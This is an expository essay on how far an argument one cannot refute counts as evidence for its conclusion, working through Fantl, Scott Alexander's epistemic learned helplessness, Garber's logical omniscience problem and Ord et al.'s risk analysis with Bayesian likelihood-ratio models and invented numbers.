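# How far an argument you cannot refute is evidence for its conclusion

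## The problem, and the probability needed to state it

An unrebutted argument is one whose steps a reader finds compelling and in which the reader, after a real attempt, has found no flaw. For example, someone with no training in ancient history reads a book that redates the pharaohs, checks what an amateur can, and finds no mistake. That person already had some opinion about the dates and must now decide how far to move towards the author's. The question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief, and probability theory supplies a way to state it exactly.

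Whether an argument can be refuted depends on who is reading it. A novice may be unable to answer an argument that a specialist refuted years ago, and an argument that nobody can answer may still contain a mistake. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A reader who has looked for a flaw and found none does not yet know that the argument is sound.

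### Find the flaw or accept the conclusion

One traditional rule says that a reader must either show where an argument goes wrong or believe its conclusion. In a line quoted in Secular Frontier's *"The Argument from Reason" (2)* (2011), the philosopher Victor Reppert states a version of this rule, that whoever accepts the premises of a valid argument ought to draw the conclusion. The blog post rejects this with a counterexample. Suppose a person's beliefs contradict one another. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so by Reppert's principle that person ought to believe every statement. The sensible response is to re-examine the premises instead. A valid argument's premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, but a reader can still either accept the conclusion or give up a premise.

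Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, describes a milder form, a supposed obligation to become less confident in one's position after hearing out a counterargument, finding each step compelling and failing to expose a flaw. He finds related demands in several writers. John Stuart Mill held in 1859 that a person who cannot refute the reasons on the opposite side has no ground for preferring either opinion and should suspend judgment. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that when two people have non-fallacious arguments for opposite moral conclusions, neither can know that their own conclusion is true. Scott Aikin held in 2011 that a belief is justified only if the believer can successfully address the standing cases against it, and Jan Willem Wieland proposed a similar condition in 2013.

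The demand has an obvious appeal, which Fantl illustrates with an imagined conversation. One person presents an argument. The other grants that the steps seem plausible but finds something fishy. He suggests a weak premise, gets a satisfactory answer, suggests another, gets an answer to that too, and finally says that he just doesn't buy it. The exchange is unsatisfying for the person who presented the argument.

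Yet nobody follows the strong form of the rule everywhere. Fantl, who goes on to defend keeping one's belief in many such cases, mentions trick proofs that 1 equals 0. A standard one starts by letting a and b both equal 1. Then a² = ab. Subtract b² from each side to get a² − b² = ab − b². Factor both sides to get (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancel the common factor (a − b) to get a + b = b, so a = 0. But a is 1, so 1 = 0. The mistake is cancelling (a − b), which means dividing by zero. A twelve-year-old who misses the mistake has no rebuttal to the argument, but would be foolish to believe that 1 equals 0.

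### Keep the prior

The opposite rule comes from *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published on his LiveJournal on 3 January 2013. The essay begins with a complaint from a friend in business, who could not find job applicants with what the friend called the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that a person given a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient, and that much of the point of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, was to find or create people who could do this. Alexander nodded along, but some hours later decided that it would be "the worst idea ever".

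His reason was that he had been both the stronger and the weaker arguer. He thought he could out-argue an average high-school dropout on almost any topic, whichever side he took, until she could say only that everything fitted together but he was still wrong. Experts could do the same to him. As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky proposed a drastic revision of ancient chronology, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox historians, whose theories were about as persuasive but could not all be true. He decided to side with the professors of archaeology.

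From this he drew a policy for ancient history. If someone gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians believe, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. His justification, which later sections test, is that if he knows a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then convincingness is no evidence either way. He concludes that the correct Bayesian action is to ignore it and keep his prior, the probability he gave the conclusion before he heard the argument.

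Summaries of the policy tend to omit its limits. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He recommends it much more broadly for other people, and thinks that taking ideas seriously is a mistake for 99% of them, 99% of the time. He is also glad that a few people never learn the habit, since only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. In 2019 he reposted the essay on Slate Star Codex with light edits. That version, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, has the same parenthesis and limits but omits the remark about CFAR.

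He also observed that clever people already behave this way about certain famous arguments. His examples include Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns the chance that we live in a computer simulation, and the doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to forecast human extinction. Alexander had never heard a coherent case against either, and had never met anyone who fully accepted them and lived accordingly. An anonymous commenter offered a rebuttal to the doomsday argument the same day, saying that it fails outright on one standard assumption about how to reason from one's own existence.

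Most of the early objections disputed the condition in the parenthesis, that false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, and not the inference drawn from it. A commenter named celandine13 wrote that judging strange claims is often not that hard. An outsider, she said, can see that a theory resting on five joint hypotheses is less likely than a theory resting on one, or that a study had 15 subjects and not 15,000. Another commenter replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as self-aware and believed that global warming was a hoax. Chris Hallquist said he had eventually worked out who was right in the dispute between evolutionists and creationists by reading the replies and counter-replies. Alexander thought that case unusual, because the prior so heavily favoured evolution and because experts had rebutted creationists point by point, which historians rarely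 do for pseudohistory.

In *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a discussion thread on the reasoning forum LessWrong, one participant distinguished understanding an argument from being unable to counter it. He said he could not help believing what he understood, but accepting whatever he could not counter would leave him open to manipulation. A second denied that CFAR wanted people to believe the best verbal argument they were given without considering the arguer's incentives or how they came to hear that argument. The friend's rule, as reported, was cruder than anything CFAR's defenders would endorse. A third accepted the parenthesis and said it restated the reader's ignorance of the topic. That seems right, and it matters because ignorance comes in degrees and the parenthesis covers only the extreme case, in which the reader cannot tell good arguments from bad ones at all.

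### Two explanations for one failure

Eight years earlier, Thomas Kelly had put the question more neutrally. In *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, Kelly (2005) asked when a person may justifiably resist an argument that is flawless as far as they can tell, and when such resistance is dogmatism. He was writing about scepticism and what David Lewis called Moorean facts (after G. E. Moore), which are things we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against them. One way to approach Kelly's question is to treat the failure to find a flaw as a fact that needs explaining. The argument may have no flaw, or it may have one that the person was unable to find.

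Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails, and *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* opposes his preference for judgments about particular cases over general principles that conflict with them. A reader can weigh the two explanations without taking a side in that dispute.

A reader can weigh the two explanations against each other. If he has good independent evidence against a conclusion and knows that he often misses flaws, he can consistently say that an argument looks sound to him but that a hidden flaw is still more likely than the truth of the conclusion. Someone who only wants to ignore the evidence against his opinion would say the same thing, and an onlooker may be unable to tell the two people apart. But the first reader can point to his outside evidence and to flaws he has missed before. He can also answer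 "I don't know" when someone asks what the truth is, because evidence against one theory need not favour any particular rival. He still needs a way to say how much weight each explanation should get.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

H stands for the claim that the argument's conclusion is true, and E for the event that the reader was given an argument for H and it stayed unrebutted. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H once E has happened. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% means one chance in favour for every nine against, or odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns odds back into a probability, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1/10, or 10%.

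Counting cases in an example with invented numbers shows why the rule works. Imagine 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 are true and 900 are false, so that a reader who knows nothing else should give each a prior of 10%. Suppose the reader ends up with an unrebutted argument for 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. That makes 60 true conclusions and 180 false ones, so a quarter of the 240 conclusions with unrebutted arguments are true. On meeting such an argument, the reader should therefore move from 10% to 25%.

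The same answer comes from a single multiplication. Divide 60% by 20% to get 3. This number is the likelihood ratio, the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false. Multiply the first term of the prior odds by it, and 1 to 9 becomes 3 to 9, which is 25%. In general:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The probability of H given E equals P(E if H is true) times the prior probability of H, divided by the overall probability of E. The probability that H is false given E has the same form, with P(E if H is false) and the prior probability that H is false. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels the overall probability of E. E then affects the odds on H only through the ratio of P(E if H is true) to P(E if H is false), so 6% and 2% would have done as well as 60% and 20%. The prior already includes everything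 the reader knew about H before seeing the argument, so using that knowledge again to discount the argument would count it twice.

For a reader who starts at 10%, different likelihood ratios give these results:

| Likelihood ratio | Odds after the argument | Probability after the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| 891 | 891 to 9 | 99% |

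Both rules can now be read as claims about the ratio. "Find the flaw or accept the conclusion" is good advice to this reader only if the ratio is very large. Reaching 99% takes a ratio of 891, so if true conclusions get an unrebutted argument 60% of the time, false ones may get one only about once in 1,500 cases. Full certainty would require that false conclusions never get one. The milder duty that Fantl describes, to lose some confidence in one's own view, assumes only that the ratio is above 1. Mill's suspension of judgment, if it means treating the two sides as equally likely, would take a ratio of 9 for this reader and a different ratio for someone who started from a different probability. Alexander's parenthesis, read as a claim about E, sets the two probabilities equal, which makes the ratio 1. In that case 60 true conclusions and 540 false ones pass the reader's inspection, and a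 tenth of these 600 are true, the same share as in the original thousand.

That arithmetic supports him on keeping the prior, but it does not support the sentence just before the parenthesis, in which he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. A reader who began at 10% and met a worthless argument should still admit a one in ten chance that the conclusion is true. Denying the slightest possibility means holding a probability of zero, and a ratio of 1 cannot bring anyone down to zero. A reader who started at zero could never leave it, because odds of 0 to 1 stay at 0 whatever number multiplies them. Even an excavation that confirmed everything Velikovsky wrote would not change that reader's mind. The phrase may be a joke, or a description of how he ends a tiresome conversation. Taken as a statement of belief, it conflicts with his own remark that a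 few stubborn people sometimes find out that the unquestionable is wrong.

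## Stating exactly what has been observed

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an event is if a conclusion is true with how probable it is if the conclusion is false, so a reader cannot estimate the ratio without first choosing the event. Someone who says there is "a good case for redating the pharaohs" might mean that an argument for the new dates exists, that somebody chose to show it to him, that he examined it for a day and found no flaw, or that informed critics have found none either. These events would not be equally surprising if the new dates were wrong, and each has its own ratio.

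### Four things a reader might report

The mere existence of an argument is almost no evidence for its conclusion. On most controversial questions, somebody has written a case that a layman cannot fault, and would have written it whichever side was right. Fantl uses this to defend keeping one's beliefs. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Sam sees trouble at home in a magic mirror and resolves to leave at once, until Galadriel points out that he already knew such things might be happening. Fantl thinks that if someone's knowledge is strong enough to withstand the fact that an unanswerable counterargument could easily exist, it will often survive meeting one. He contrasts this with a case Gilbert Harman discussed in 1973. A person who knows that Tom stole a book has no particular reason to expect evidence of Tom's innocence, so if such evidence turns up, the person may no longer know that Tom did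 it.

Expecting an argument to exist somewhere is different from expecting to come across it and fail to answer it. How much coming across it adds depends on how it reached the reader. A teacher who hands out the best case for each side every week would have supplied an argument whether or not its conclusion was true, whereas a friend who passes on only arguments that have survived her own checking gives the reader a little information. The length of the examination matters too. Finding no mistake in a 400-page book after a month of looking is stronger evidence than finding none after five minutes.

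The thousand conclusions imagined earlier, 100 true and 900 false, can illustrate the differences. All the counts below are invented.

| What the reader knows | True conclusions | False conclusions | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument for H exists | 100 | 900 | 1 | 10% |
| Someone also showed it to the reader | 80 | 540 | 1.3 | 13% |
| The reader also examined it for a day and found no flaw | 60 | 180 | 3 | 25% |
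| Informed critics also examined it and found no flaw | 50 | 45 | 10 | 53% |

Each row includes everything in the rows above it, so the ratio of 10 replaces the ratio of 3. Multiplying 1.3, 3 and 10 together would give about 82%, when the counts support only 53%. E is the event in the row with the ratio of 3. Readers who know more than that should use what they know. They should not fall back on "some argument exists" to protect an opinion, or use the critics' row without reason to think that critics have looked.

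The percentages also have to describe a kind of argument, because a single argument either has a flaw or does not, and so has no frequency of being flawed. Fantl therefore defines his probabilities over arguments that share the salient features of the one being considered. For the pharaohs, those might be book-length arguments by outsiders that rely on ancient king lists.

### Content and appearance

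None of the four descriptions includes the argument's premises. Bayesian argumentation, a research programme that the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford did much to develop, starts from them. It treats the premises as the evidence in Bayes' rule and the conclusion as the hypothesis (Zenker 2012, *Bayesian Argumentation*). *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues 2023) adopts the same approach because an argument's form is a poor guide to its force. If someone denies that a book is in the library on the ground that the moon is made of cheese, the reply has the form of a counterargument but no force. An argument's force depends on how much more probable the stated reason is if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

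Suppose an author argues that an ancient city burned two centuries later than historians believe, and cites a radiocarbon date from charred grain. The content question is how much more likely a laboratory would be to report that date if the city burned late. The appearance question is how much more likely a given reader would be to end up with an argument he cannot fault if the city burned late. The answers can differ widely. Suppose the ratio is 20 for the content and 3 for the appearance, both invented numbers. A reader who initially gives the late date a 10% probability would raise it to 69% using the content ratio, but only to 25% using the appearance ratio.

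Multiplying the two would give a ratio of 60 and a probability of 87%, which counts the same support twice. After the reader has taken the radiocarbon date into account, the only further factor that Bayes' rule allows is

P(no flaw found if H is true, given this content) / P(no flaw found if H is false, given this content)

Once the text of the argument is fixed, whether the reader spots a mistake depends on the text and his skill, and hardly at all on when the city burned. The factor is therefore close to 1. Fantl makes the same point with a large circle printed on the page. Seeing the circle is evidence that it is there. The fact that one has this visual evidence is also evidence, but it adds no further support. In Zenker's volume, Hahn, Oaksford and Adam Harris likewise combine the reliability of a source and the content of its reports in a single model. Earlier work had often treated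 them as independent routes to persuasion.

This raises an objection to using E at all. In a 2010 passage that Fantl quotes, the philosopher Roger White writes of drawing a conclusion, "My evidence consists in the premises from which I reasoned." He does not take his evidence to be only that the conclusion seems right to him. An archaeologist who reads about the charred grain has learned a radiocarbon date, and it would be odd for her to ignore it and reason only from the fact that an argument about grain had impressed her.

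Fantl's answer relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about one's evidence or about how well one is handling it. He borrows an example from David Christensen. A man solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that he has taken a drug that severely impairs 80% of people at such puzzles. He is among the 20% it does not affect, and his answer follows from the facts of the puzzle. Christensen thinks the man should still become much less confident in his answer. He should set aside, or "bracket", the facts of the puzzle and go by what he knows about his own reliability. Fantl adds a milder drug that makes good arguments seem somewhat better than they are to 80% of those who take it. Someone who learns he has taken it should lower his confidence in an argument that seemed decisive, but should still think the conclusion likely.

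Fantl thinks a lack of training can have much the same effect as the drug. On his view, a novice who cannot evaluate radiocarbon evidence should set aside its content and use the weaker fact that an argument of this kind seemed flawless to him. White thinks a competent deduction should count for something, so he doubts Christensen's verdict about the man who solved the puzzle correctly. Fantl replies that this doubt does not help the novice, whose step from premises to conclusion is not competent even when it happens to be right. The reply seems correct, but it doesn't undermine White's point as applied to the archaeologist.

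### When the reader can use the content directly

If fallibility is a reason to bracket, or set aside, the content of an opponent's argument, it seems an equally good reason to bracket the content of one's own. Each side then has only an argument that seems flawless to somebody. Fantl therefore needs a reason to treat an opponent's argument differently from one's own. He considers trusting perception over theory but rejects it, because an audience at a magic show should trust the theory that rabbits do not appear from nowhere over what it sees. He settles on expertise. On his view, readers should distrust their reaction to an argument that uses kinds of evidence, methods or principles for which they lack the background knowledge or skill, but they may rely on content they know how to judge.

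Understanding an argument is not enough to judge it. In Fantl's example, an argument against revoking someone's honorary degree lists the recipient's good works. A reader can learn every item and still have no idea what the list omits. Similarly, to judge a statistical argument, a reader would have to know which statistical objections an opponent could raise. Each additional kind of evidence adds to what the reader must know, so an argument that combines radiocarbon dates, pottery styles and eclipse records is harder to judge than one that uses any of them alone.

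Fantl also proposes that the reader has enough expertise if the argument could give him knowledge of its conclusion without outside help. This test is hard to apply to oneself, because a reader who knows too little to see a flaw may also not see that he needs training. It is more practical to check whether he could list the usual ways arguments of this type go wrong before reading anyone's criticism. For the burned city, he would need to ask whether the sample was contaminated and whether the grain came from the burned layer. If those questions would not have occurred to him, he should use E.

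Many readers will be able to assess only part of an argument. Suppose a reader understands radiocarbon dating but cannot read the inscriptions a paper also cites. He can use the date directly, but he has observed only that he found no flaw in the argument from the inscriptions. He must then estimate how often he would find no flaw in such an argument, given the date he has already counted.

### What a valid deduction can teach

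A reader may already accept every premise of a purely deductive argument. He then learns from it that his own beliefs entail H, but the standard version of Bayesian theory cannot represent this kind of learning. The theory requires beliefs to be coherent, meaning that no set of bets made in accordance with them loses in every possible state of the world. A logical truth holds in every possible state, so anyone who bets against one always loses. Coherence thus seems to require certainty about every logical truth, including every truth of the form "these premises entail H". Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. If L is such a truth and P(L) is 1, then P(H given L) = P(H and L) / P(L) = P(H), so hearing a proof of L does not change the probability of H.

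In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested a solution, which was roughly to judge a person's bets only against the possibilities that the person has not yet ruled out, so that an undiscovered contradiction can still count as possible. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber found it absurd that the theory treats not knowing the smallest prime above one million as irrational, but allows not knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress.

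Garber was responding to a case that Clark Glymour had used against the Bayesians. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1 and conditioning on it could not raise the probability of the theory. Garber replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered a logical relation between the theory and the anomaly. He compared two ways to represent such a discovery. The first lets a person's probabilities start out incoherent and requires only that he repair them as he learns more logic. Garber objected that this gives too little guidance, because a person can restore coherence by either raising or lowering his confidence in the theory. The second, which Garber eventually defended, treats "the theory entails the anomaly"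 as a proposition that a person can be unsure of and then condition on once he learns it.

An invented example shows what conditioning on an entailment does. Before seeing the argument, a reader divides his confidence like this:

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 25% | 35% |
| Some premise false | 5% | 35% |

The reader gives the premises 60% and H only 30%. He then becomes certain that the premises entail H, which rules out the 35% in which the premises are true and H is false. If this discovery favours none of the other three combinations, which add up to 65%, H rises to 30/65, or 46%, and the premises fall to 25/65, or 38%. The premises lose more probability than H gains, as the counterexample to Reppert's rule would lead one to expect. An argument that has merely survived inspection does not make him certain of the entailment, so it should change his probabilities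 by less.

Philosophers still dispute whether Garber solved Glymour's problem. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach like Garber's can solve it and that classical Bayesianism already has a solution. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises later attempts to extend the idea to theories that explain the old evidence without entailing it. The dispute is about how old evidence confirms theories, and whatever its outcome, an ordinary reader can be unsure whether some premises entail a conclusion.

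*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including unproved conjectures and the outputs of long computations, and revises these probabilities over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. The procedure qualifies as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and can risk only a finite amount could make unlimited profits from its prices. The prices become coherent in the limit, and they can predict which statements are provable before the proofs are found. The procedure therefore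 gives a principled way to assign intermediate probabilities to logical claims. It does not give a probability for an informal argument about the Bronze Age, and a reader still needs an estimate of how often such arguments go unrefuted when they are wrong.

### Soundness and the truth of the conclusion

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. To keep soundness and truth apart, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of an event X according to whether the argument about it is sound, which they write as A (the symbol ¬ means "not"):

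P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

If a deductive argument for H is sound, H must be true, so P(H|A) is 1. Suppose that a reader, having weighed everything he knows, gives the argument a 40% chance of being sound and gives H a 10% chance if it is not. He should then give H a probability of 40% + (10% × 60%), or 46%, so he can think the argument is probably flawed and still give its conclusion almost an even chance. It also follows from P(H|A) being 1 that he cannot consistently think the argument is more likely to be sound than H is to be true. Someone who is nearly certain that 1 does not equal 0 must be nearly certain that any given proof that 1 equals 0 contains a mistake, however good the proof looks.

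Ord and colleagues examined scientific estimates of the chance of very unlikely catastrophes. They call an argument sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct, and its conclusion may itself be a probability. In their main example, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. They suppose that the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility that the report is sound contributes 0.999 × one in a billion to the probability of catastrophe, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

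Ord and colleagues accept that an unknown error in an argument could generally mean the true risk is lower than stated just as easily as higher. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so nearly any value that applies if the report is wrong will be higher. The LessWrong post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* reaches the same result by considering what the reader would believe without the argument. If an election model gives the incumbent all but one chance in a billion and the model turns out to have a bug, the reader goes back towards even odds. In a lottery with a billion players, however, he already started at one in a billion for each player, and a mistake about how the lottery works gives him no reason to favour any of them. The post also shows that a reader who trusts an argument 99%, and would return to his prior if it failed,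 can let it cut the probability of something by a factor of 100 at most. For less extreme conclusions the correction can be tiny, and Ord and colleagues suggest it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and one should take such reports at face value, the estimate would be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. They concede that no argument can reduce its own chance of failure to zero, but say that further independent arguments can reduce the chance that all of them fail.

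Ord and colleagues collected error rates to show that one in a thousand is not too high a guess for the chance of a flaw. Journals in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had retracted 6.3 papers in every 100,000. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Retractions miss serious flaws that nobody noticed, and a rounding error may not affect a paper's conclusion. The figures also predate 2008 and describe articles that had passed peer review. None of them can be used as the chance that a persuasive book by an outsider is flawed. Nor do they measure P(E if H is false), because the researchers did not start from false conclusions and count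 how many had compelling arguments.

An argument can fail because its theory, its model or its calculation is wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Ord and colleagues recommend estimating separately the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate if the theory is, and that the calculation is correct, then multiplying them. Even small chances of error add up over a long argument. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year of operation. If each of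 its roughly 30 steps had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

The safety case did have a gap. It used the long survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural particle collisions as evidence that such collisions are harmless. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. By then the collider had been running for five years. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the problem, they calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year. The original argument was therefore flawed, but its conclusion was true if their correction is right.

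## Deriving the likelihood ratio and finding when it is near one

A true conclusion can have a good argument or, as probably happened with the collider, a flawed one whose flaw the reader misses. A false conclusion cannot have a sound deductive argument, so if a reader cannot refute a deductive argument for one, the reader must have missed a flaw. The likelihood ratio depends on how often each of these cases occurs, and for deductive arguments a reader can calculate it from four numbers.

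The model below uses two existing ideas, though none of the writers discussed so far proposed the model itself. The first, from Fantl, is that whether a reader finds an argument flawless depends partly on the reader. The second is that convincing arguments are hard to write, and that for many false claims a clever person with ordinary resources cannot produce one. The pseudonymous blogger dkl9 (2023) made this second point in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replying to an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, which warned that an argument is no evidence for its conclusion if the arguer chose the conclusion in advance.

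### Counting the arguments that survive

Suppose that writers set out to prove 1,000 claims about the ancient world, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. They use only deductive arguments. The following numbers are invented:

- When a claim is true, its author has a good argument for it 60% of the time (s = 0.6).
- An author without a good argument manages to write a flawed one that looks compelling 80% of the time (c = 0.8).
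- The reader wrongly believes that a good argument is flawed 10% of the time (a = 0.1, the false-alarm rate).
- The reader finds the flaw in a flawed argument half the time (r = 0.5, the rebuttal skill).

Of the 100 true claims, 60 have good arguments. The reader wrongly faults six of these, leaving 54. Another 32 true claims have compelling but flawed arguments, and the reader misses the flaw in 16. That makes 70 true claims with unrebutted arguments. None of the 900 false claims has a good argument, but 720 have compelling flawed ones, and the reader misses the flaw in 360. So 70 of the 430 claims with unrebutted arguments are true, and the reader's confidence in such a claim should rise from 10% to 16%.

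In symbols:

P(E|H) = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)c(1 − r)

P(E|¬H) = c(1 − r)

The term s(1 − a) covers good arguments that the reader accepts, and (1 − s)c(1 − r) covers true claims that get through on a flawed argument. P(E|¬H) is the false-success rate, the chance that a false conclusion of this kind ends up with an argument that this reader cannot rebut. Dividing P(E|H) by it gives

likelihood ratio = (1 − s) + s(1 − a) / [c(1 − r)]

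If only the reader's rebuttal skill changes, the results are:

| r | P(E if H is true) | P(E if H is false) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.828 | 0.72 | 1.15 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.572 | 0.08 | 7.15 | 44% |

Catching nine-tenths of flaws instead of half helps this reader a great deal, because it cuts the false-success rate to a fifth of what it was, but catching half instead of a tenth barely helps.

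### What the model assumes

The model has one arguer, who would argue for H whether or not it was true and shows the reader a single argument. If the arguer has a good argument, they use it, and it looks compelling unless the reader wrongly faults it. The values of c and r do not depend on whether H is true.

Real authors break these assumptions. An author with a rigorous argument may publish a simpler one that contains a mistake, thinking the public would prefer it. If half the authors with good arguments did this, s would in effect fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the ratio for the reader who catches half of all flaws would fall from 1.75 to about 1.4. Flawed arguments may also be easier to write for true claims than for false ones, because there is more real evidence to draw on. This has less effect on the ratio, which rises only from 1.75 to 1.8 for the same reader if c is raised to 0.9 for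 true claims alone.

The model also assumes that a reader either finds a flaw or does not, whereas in Fantl's account he can be certain, fairly sure or merely suspicious that a particular step is the faulty one. Fantl still calls an argument "apparently flawless" when the reader finds each step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about where it fails, so someone estimating r should not count vague hunches as successes. Fantl defines exposing a flaw as explaining why the argument fails to justify its conclusion, so the estimate should also exclude cases in which the reader inferred that there must be a mistake somewhere because he was sure the conclusion was false.

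### Good arguments for false conclusions

Most arguments about history or politics are inductive. Their premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, so a good argument can have a false conclusion. Fantl imagines a murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The prints support his innocence, but he is guilty. The argument for his innocence has no flaw for him to find, because Fantl does not count being merely inductive as a flaw.

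Let m be the chance that a good but misleading argument exists when H is false. The general form of the false-success rate is

P(E|¬H) = m(1 − a) + (1 − m)c(1 − r)

For strictly deductive arguments, m is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If m is 0.2 and nothing else changes, the three ratios fall from 1.15, 1.75 and 7.15 to about 1.10, 1.40 and 2.34. The ratio falls most for the best of the three readers, because skill at finding flaws doesn't help against an argument that has none. Even a reader who caught every flaw would have a ratio of only s/m, which is 3 here. With deductive arguments, the same reader could be certain of any conclusion whose argument survived.

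A case that Fantl adapts from Todd Dilling shows that an unskilled reader can still learn a lot. A surgeon tells a patient that a bone in his wrist is fractured. The patient, who has no training in reading X-rays, later sees his own X-ray in the company doctor's office with a note saying "No visible fracture", and he can see none either. Fantl agrees that the patient no longer knows that the bone is broken, because an X-ray like this would be surprising if it were. Here H is the claim that the bone is intact. The X-ray does show no fracture, so r is irrelevant and the ratio is s/m. If 95% of intact wrists and 15% of broken ones produced such an X-ray (invented figures), the ratio would be about 6.3. Fantl adds that the case would be different if the company doctor was certain to produce something reassuring whether or not the bone was broken.

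### When the ratio is one or less

Subtracting P(E|¬H) from P(E|H) shows which way the evidence points:

P(E|H) − P(E|¬H) = (s − m) × [(1 − a) − c(1 − r)]

The ratio is one when this difference is zero. If s equals m, good arguments are as common for false claims as for true ones, and the reader's skill cannot help. If s and m differ, the ratio is one exactly when

c(1 − r) = 1 − a

The ratio is 1 when an arguer without a good argument gets past the reader as often as an arguer with one. In the first row of the table, flawed arguments succeed 72% of the time and good ones 90%. If c rose from 0.8 to 1, so that every false claim had a compelling argument, both figures would be 90% and the ratio would drop from 1.15 to 1. The ratio can also be 1 for a reader who finds many flaws. When c is 1, someone who spots 60% of real flaws but also imagines flaws in 60% of good arguments learns nothing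 from an unrebutted argument.

A small s brings the ratio close to one even for a competent reader. For example, hardly anybody could have a good argument for a claim about what a Bronze Age king privately thought of his brother, even if the claim were true. If s is 0.05 and the other numbers are as in the middle row of the table, the ratio is only 1.06. The reader catches half of the flawed arguments, but nearly every argument he sees on this subject is flawed, including those for true claims.

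The ratio falls below one when s is greater than m and flawed arguments survive more often than good ones. This could happen if careful authors add qualifications that an inexperienced reader mistakes for weaknesses, while careless authors write smoothly. Suppose the arguments are deductive, with s = 0.6, a = 0.3, c = 1 and r = 0.05. Good arguments then survive 70% of the time and flawed ones 95% of the time. P(E|H) is 0.80, P(E|¬H) is 0.95 and the ratio is about 0.84. A reader who initially gave H a probability of 10% should lower it to about 8.6% after finding no flaw.

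This reader thinks he has found a flaw in 30% of good arguments and 5% of flawed ones. Since every claim in this example has a compelling argument, the chance that he thinks he has found a flaw is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 20%, if H is true and only 5% if H is false. His objection is therefore evidence for the conclusion he is objecting to, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and should raise its probability from 10% to 31%.

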